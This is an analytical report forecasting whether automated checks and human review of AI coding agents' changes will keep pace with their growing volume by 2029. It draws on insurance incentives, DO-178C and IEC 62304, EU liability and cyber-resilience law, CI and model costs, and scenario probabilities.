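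Insurance can weaken or strengthen the reasons to check. In the earlier example, a firm that bore all the damage spent 30 minutes checking each change, which cut expected damage from 200 dollars to 10. If an insurer covered all the damage for a flat premium, the firm would gain nothing by checking. But an insurer that could confirm the firm spent those 30 minutes could charge up to 190 dollars less per change, while the checking costs the firm 30 dollars.

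Catalini and colleagues expect firms to sell "Liability-as-a-Service", in which a provider both produces work with an agent and insures the results. They give no data on premiums or claims to support this prediction. Insurers usually set prices from past losses, which become a less useful guide when customers switch to a new model every few months. A flaw in one popular agent could also cause claims from many customers at once, which would give an insurer good reason to exclude that risk.

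### What safety standards demand

For decades, aviation has required riskier software to pass more checks. Its software standard, DO-178C, sorts programs by the worst effect a failure could have. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, 30 of them checked by someone independent of the developer. Software whose failure would have only a minor effect has to meet 26, two of them checked independently.

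Part of the expense comes from a testing rule for the top level, which requires tests to show that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. A decision with five conditions needs at least six tests, compared with two to see both outcomes and 32 to try every combination. In a study published in 2000, Dupuy and Leveson applied this rule to satellite control software. It took about 40% of their testing time but exposed important errors that their functional tests had missed. One old project isn't enough to establish the usual cost, and companies publish few figures.

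The medical software standard IEC 62304 has tiered requirements, and the strictest apply to software that could contribute to death or serious injury. There are few public figures on how much the standard adds to development costs.

Both standards make every later change more expensive because the developer has to repeat the affected checks and update the records. This encourages manufacturers to release less often and to argue for a lower class. It also encourages them to keep dangerous functions in a small, separate part of the program, which is useful. Agents could write many of the required tests, but under the aviation rules a tool must be shown to be reliable before it can replace a required check without anyone verifying its output.

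### European law reaches ordinary software

Two recent European Union laws extend outside pressure to software that has no special safety standard. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of hardware and software products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products and explicitly counts software as a product.

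| | Cyber Resilience Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Reporting since 11 September 2026, main duties from 11 December 2027 | Products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026 |
| Who acts | National authorities | Injured people, through the courts |
| What matters | Security of the product and of the maker's processes | Injury, damage to property, and lost or corrupted data |
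| Consequence | Removal from the market, or fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Compensation, without proof of fault |
| Important gaps | Faults that don't affect security | Purely financial losses, property and data used only for work, and non-commercial open-source software |

The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the directive's coverage from products released "after 9 December" to those released "after 8 December". The law firm Covington (2025) says member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December, and it expects claims to increase. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates for that act in July 2026, eight months after the Commission proposed a broader simplification of its digital rules.

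The Product Liability Directive raises the share of damage that a firm bears, and a contract can't remove that liability. A firm can defend itself by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, but not by citing a shortage of reviewers. It also remains liable for defects caused by its updates, or by its failure to supply updates needed for safety, so each change a coding agent ships can create a new liability.

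Keeping evidence also becomes more valuable. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the firm doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A firm that never tested its software has less to disclose, but it also has less evidence to rebut a presumption.

The Cyber Resilience Act works through duties rather than compensation. Its annex, as reproduced by cyberresilienceact.eu, requires "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. Since September, makers have also had to report security flaws that attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send a first warning, 72 hours to send a full notification, and 14 days after a fix becomes available to send a final report.

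Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that products on the market before December 2027 are generally exempt from the main duties unless their makers substantially modify them later, but the reporting duty applies to them regardless. A modification is substantial if it affects compliance with the security requirements or changes the product's intended purpose. A team whose agents merge hundreds of changes a week will have to decide which of them qualify, and will have a financial incentive to decide that none do.

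Neither law would do much about the shop's invoices, because the fault isn't a security problem and an unjustified shipping charge is a purely financial loss.

### Paperwork or evidence?

Critics argue that mandates produce documents instead of evidence, and the Cyber Resilience Act gives them some support. Stanislavova (2026) explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* that most makers will assess their own products, document how they comply and sign a declaration. Only higher-risk products, such as firewalls and smart cards, need an independent check. Agents make the problem worse because they can write a convincing risk assessment in minutes, so a thick file is no longer even some sign of effort.

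A rule can require evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a regulator or customer can ask for a test that anyone can rerun on the exact version of the software being sold, or for a proof that a proof checker accepts. Writing a description of a test now costs almost nothing, but running the test is also cheap, so an honest firm gives up little by providing this evidence. Independent checks for high-risk products work on the same principle, but they require enough qualified assessors.

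Liability also limits how much paperwork can protect a firm. Under the Product Liability Directive, a firm must compensate people injured by its defective software even if its compliance records are perfect. If the software breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court presumes a defect, so a false declaration of compliance may not protect the firm in court. Liability is a weaker safeguard against harms that are small, widespread or difficult to trace, because few people will sue. For those harms, a mandate can easily produce paperwork without real checking unless someone outside the firm sometimes reruns the checks.

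## Will cost erode oversight by 2029?

Human review has become rarer at one company whose output grew quickly, but in open source, the share of agents' changes that get a human review has risen since mid-2025. Predicting which trend will be typical at the end of 2029 requires questions that can be answered from merge and spending records.

### Three measures

| Measure | What counts | Latest comparable figure |
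|---|---|---|
| Automated checking | Merged agentic pull requests whose final version passed tests on a machine the agent didn't control, including tests it didn't write for that change | Open source to August 2025: checks succeeded for about 44% and never ran for 18% |
| Human review | Merged agentic pull requests on which someone other than the person who started the agent commented on the code or recorded a test | One company, April 2026: 21% of all pull requests had a written human comment, down from about 39% |
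| Spending ratio | Spending on CI, AI review and reviewers' time, divided by spending on agents' models and sandboxes | Example bill for an agentic pull request: 5.1 |

None of these figures matches its definition exactly. The 44% includes projects where the agent wrote the only relevant tests, and the 21% covers pull requests from people as well as agents.

The spending ratio is the hardest to interpret. It falls from 5.1 to 1.5 if the example bill's 5 dollars for model tokens is replaced with the 19 dollars per pull request that the company paid for Claude Code, even though the amount of checking stays the same. A falling ratio is a warning only if one of the two shares is also falling. Companies also have to separate the minutes their tests use from those their agents use, because both run on the same metered machines.

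For this forecast, a form of checking keeps up if its share at the end of 2029 is at least three-quarters of its early 2026 level in the same organizations. At the company above, humans would have to write comments on at least about 16% of pull requests.

### How large is the bill now?

GitHub counted 2.1 billion CI minutes partway through a week in April. At 0.6 cents a minute, that many minutes every week would cost about $655 million a year. Some of the minutes were free to customers, and others ran on more expensive machines. If minutes have grown as fast as runs since 2025, the total is now about 4 billion a week, or $1.25 billion a year at the same price.

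The 655 million dollars is small next to spending on models. The company that doubled its output paid 856 dollars per developer per month for Claude Code. At that rate, 655 million dollars would cover about 64,000 developers for a year. That company was a heavy user, but even at a tenth of its rate, the money would cover only 640,000.

Dividing April's CI minutes by the 90 million pull requests merged in GitHub's peak month last spring gives about 100 minutes per merge, or 60 cents. The example bill included 6 dollars of CI per merged change, so the average project tests far less than the example assumes. Most organizations could therefore afford much more automated checking, and machine prices alone are unlikely to force them to cut it.

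### How fast is volume growing?

Recent growth rates are too high to extrapolate to 2029. In August 2026, GitHub said commits had doubled in the last four months (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). If they kept doubling every four months until the end of 2029, they would multiply about a thousandfold.

Yearly comparisons are steadier. 新智元's *一个月73.8亿次提交！GitHub被AI代码挤爆，增配400万核还不够* (2026), a Chinese report based on GitHub's posts, puts Actions runs at 3.26 billion in September, more than four times the number a year earlier. Merged pull requests grew almost fourfold. Monthly pushes, which upload commits to GitHub, rose from 690 million to 3.35 billion.

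Growth was much slower before that. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* reports that the Actions minutes developers used for tests rose 35% in 2025.

Higher prices haven't stopped the growth so far. AI World notes that model providers reduced their token subsidies around April, yet agents' share of new code kept rising. A lack of demand for more software may slow growth more than prices do. In data from four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. Companies have little reason to keep making more changes that bring no new users. Software that few people use also does little damage when it fails, so some of the added code needs less checking.

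Doubling each year is a reasonable central assumption, since it lies between the 35% growth of 2025 and the fourfold growth of 2026. It would still mean eight times as many changes by the end of 2029.

### What machines and models will cost

GitHub's list prices for CI machines have not risen since the cut in January 2026, but its capacity is under strain. According to 新智元, GitHub's older data centers ran out of electrical power, and the surrounding region could not supply more. GitHub therefore moved work to Microsoft's cloud, whose share of the load rose from 12% in May to about 58% in August. Tom's Hardware attributes a surge in demand for data-center processors to AI agents and reports that AI data centers are also absorbing the supply of memory and storage.

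A shortage could raise prices, but the effect on verification budgets would be modest. Doubling the CI rate would add $4.32 to the example pull request, compared with $25 for its human review. Delays and outages are a bigger risk, because a team that can't get a test result may merge without one. Better design can relieve some of the strain without more processors. In GitHub's internal tests, its new code storage handled up to 35 times as many writes per second as the old system.

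The cost of using models could rise or fall. In *GitHub Copilot Gains Autonomous Agent Capabilities*, Cross (2026) reports GitHub's claim that Copilot Fusion halves the cost of a task and takes about 40% less time than a leading agent. But agents are also taking on longer tasks, which use more tokens. Bhati cites an average of 27.2 million tokens per attempt on SWE-Marathon, a benchmark of long programming tasks. If the price of a token halves but a task needs four times as many tokens, the task costs twice as much.

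Longer tasks may reduce CI runs more than human review. If an agent submits one large change instead of eight small ones, CI may need only an eighth as many runs, but a reviewer still has about the same amount of code to read, and it may be harder to follow. Bhati also cites Google's estimate that authors spend about 60 minutes actively guiding an average change from review to merge. At 100 dollars an hour, that time costs four times as much as the review in the example bill.

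### How good will AI reviewers get?

GitHub recently rebuilt its AI reviewer so that several models examine a change independently and the system merges their findings. *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026) reports that mixing models raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2% at the same 3-dollar budget, which cut the share missed by about an eighth. Yang and colleagues found no such gain in earlier experiments, so the benefit probably depends on which models a team combines and how it merges their findings.

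In those experiments, the share of bugs missed by the best single model also fell from 52% to 28% in five months. If that share halved every year from now on, it would be about 3.5% at the end of 2029. With eight times as many changes and the same number of bugs in each, that improvement would only keep the number of escaped bugs about where it is today.

A shared benchmark would make this easier to track. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) is an open one built from representative GitHub pull requests. It comes from GitHub, which sells an AI reviewer, so results from other groups would carry more weight.

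### What others predict

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Catalini and colleagues | AI transforms the world economy within 12 to 24 months, and agents' abilities outgrow what people can afford to verify | Academics whose paper also advises companies and investors |
| April 2026 | Kyle Daigle, GitHub | 14 billion commits in 2026 if growth is linear, and more in practice | Sells code hosting and CI |
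| May 2026 | Gartner | By 2027, more than 65% of teams using coding agents treat code editors as optional, and validation moves to automated platforms | Sells advice to technology buyers |
| June 2026 | Gartner | By 2028, AI coding costs more than the average developer's salary | The same |
| November 2026 | 新智元 | The bottleneck moves from storing code to merging it, and then to who signs off | Technology news outlet |

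Only Daigle's figure can already be checked against later data. His 14 billion commits a year works out to about 1.2 billion a month, but even the lower of GitHub's two commit counts had reached 2.9 billion a month by August. Daigle was right when he joked, in the post Willison quotes, that growth would not stay linear. Forecasts that assume steady growth have been too low this year.

The salary prediction by Gartner (2026) depends heavily on the salary used for comparison, which the release does not specify. Heavy users like the company above pay about $10,300 per developer per year. Their spending per developer would have to grow about 2.5-fold each year to overtake a salary of $120,000 by the end of 2028, or about 1.7-fold to overtake one of $40,000. Gartner expects rising token use and higher model prices to drive the increase. Bhati treats the forecast as a sign of what managers worry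 about rather than a measured trend, which seems right.

Expensive agents might help oversight. If a developer's agents cost 10,000 dollars a month and produced 44 pull requests, the same number as at that company, each would cost about 226 dollars, and a 25-dollar review would add only 11%. High prices would also slow the growth in pull requests. But managers who need to save money may cut verification instead of agents. Many are already looking for savings. Bhati cites a survey in which 98% of specialists in managing technology costs now handle AI spending, up from 31% two years earlier.

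Gartner's May prediction (2026) that control and validation will move to automated platforms bears more directly on oversight. Catalini and colleagues expect the current arrangement, in which people check agents' work, to be unstable, but they also describe a better outcome in which society invests in verification as agents improve. They predict the direction of change but not its rate, so their prediction will be hard to score in 2029. None of these forecasts includes a number for how many changes a person will review.

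### Three cases for the end of 2029

Suppose the number of agentic changes grows by a factor $n$ each year, the resources for checking them by a factor $b$, and the resources that each check needs by a factor $c$. The amount of checking per change after three years, relative to today, is then

$$\left(\frac{b}{n \times c}\right)^3$$

The resource is money for automated checks and reviewers' time for human review. The growth rates below are assumptions chosen to illustrate each case, and the probabilities are the author's judgment.

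| | Both keep up | Only automated checks keep up | Neither keeps up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic changes, per year | × 2 | × 2 | × 3 |
| Money for automated checks, per year | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 2 |
| Cost of an automated check, per year | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 1 |
| Reviewers' hours, per year | × 1.15 | × 1.15 | × 1.1 |
| Minutes needed per human review, per year | × 0.55 | × 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Automated checking per change after three years | 123% of today's | 123% of today's | 30% of today's |
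| Human review per change after three years | 114% of today's | 37% of today's | 10% of today's |
| A 21% human review share becomes | 24% | 8% | 2% |
| Probability (author's judgment) | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The remaining combination, in which human review keeps up but automated checking doesn't, has a probability close to zero because machines are much easier to add than experienced reviewers.

**Both keep up (20%).** A 15-minute review would have to shrink to about two and a half minutes without losing its substance. AI could help by explaining changes and directing reviewers to the risky parts. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) says that having agents sort incoming pull requests has changed how he uses his time. But a sixfold gain in three years is a lot to expect, and he also points out that people read no faster than they used to.

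This outcome is more likely to come from slower growth in volume. If reviewers' hours grow by 15% a year and reviews get 20% shorter each year, human review stays above the three-quarters threshold as long as volume grows by no more than about 58% a year. That rate is well below this year's pace but above the 35% growth in test minutes in 2025.

**Only automated checks keep up (65%).** Automated checks cost little compared with the agents they check, and companies can buy more of them within minutes. Human reviewers are already short of time, and at the company that doubled its output, AI review has largely covered the shortfall. Formal rules may not prevent this. 新智元 quotes GitHub's principle that unreviewed changes must not enter the main branch, but GitHub also lets projects count an AI reviewer's approval toward the required approvals.

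**Neither keeps up (15%).** Volume triples every year, and a hardware shortage stops checks from getting cheaper. Many teams would still run CI on every change but with fewer tests, so the quality of the evidence might fall before the measured share does. The main argument against this case is that automated checks cost so little. A company that can afford 27 times as many changes can usually afford to test them, unless it bears very little of the damage from bad changes or can't get the machines. This case is more likely in projects that never had good tests.

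A team that reads only the riskiest 8% of its changes may still control its software well if it can quickly undo the rest. A fairer test of oversight than the amount of human review is to pick merged agentic changes at random and check whether a named person can explain and reverse each one within a day. There seems to be no published baseline for this test. In the author's judgment, there is about a 60% chance that organizations that use agents heavily will typically do worse on it at the end of 2029 than they would today, mainly because of the cost of people's attention. This estimate assumes that oversight declines in about 70% of outcomes where automated checks keep up but human review doesn't, and in nearly all outcomes where neither does.

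### Why the favored case could be wrong

The best reason to doubt that human review will fall behind is that review became more common in open source while agents' output was growing. On this view, the unreviewed merges of 2025 came from people trying out a new tool, and organizations add review once the work matters. The company with declining review is a single case with an unusual output target. Liability law and customers' demands could push other companies toward more review.

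This evidence justifies a 20% chance that both keep up, but doesn't make that the most likely outcome. The open-source figure counts any human review, and in about 40% of agents' pull requests the only reviewer was the person who had started the agent. Maintainers can also close or refuse submissions when they run out of time, whereas a company that pays for its agents' output has more reason to let the work through.

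Several observations before 2029 would change these odds.

| Observation | Change in the odds |
|---|---|
| Merged agentic changes grow by less than 58% a year for two years | Both keep up: from 20% to about 40% |
| Records from several large companies show written human comments holding steady while volume doubles | Both keep up: to about 45% |
| Hosted CI rates double, or providers ration minutes for six months | Neither keeps up: from 15% to about 25% |
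| More than 30% of merged agentic pull requests in popular projects run no checks | Neither keeps up: to about 35% |
| AI reviewers miss less than 10% of serious bugs in private code | Only automated checks keep up: to about 75% |

The last change would make human review decline faster, because companies would have less reason to pay for it. It would also make the decline less harmful to software quality, though people would still know less about what agents had put into their code.
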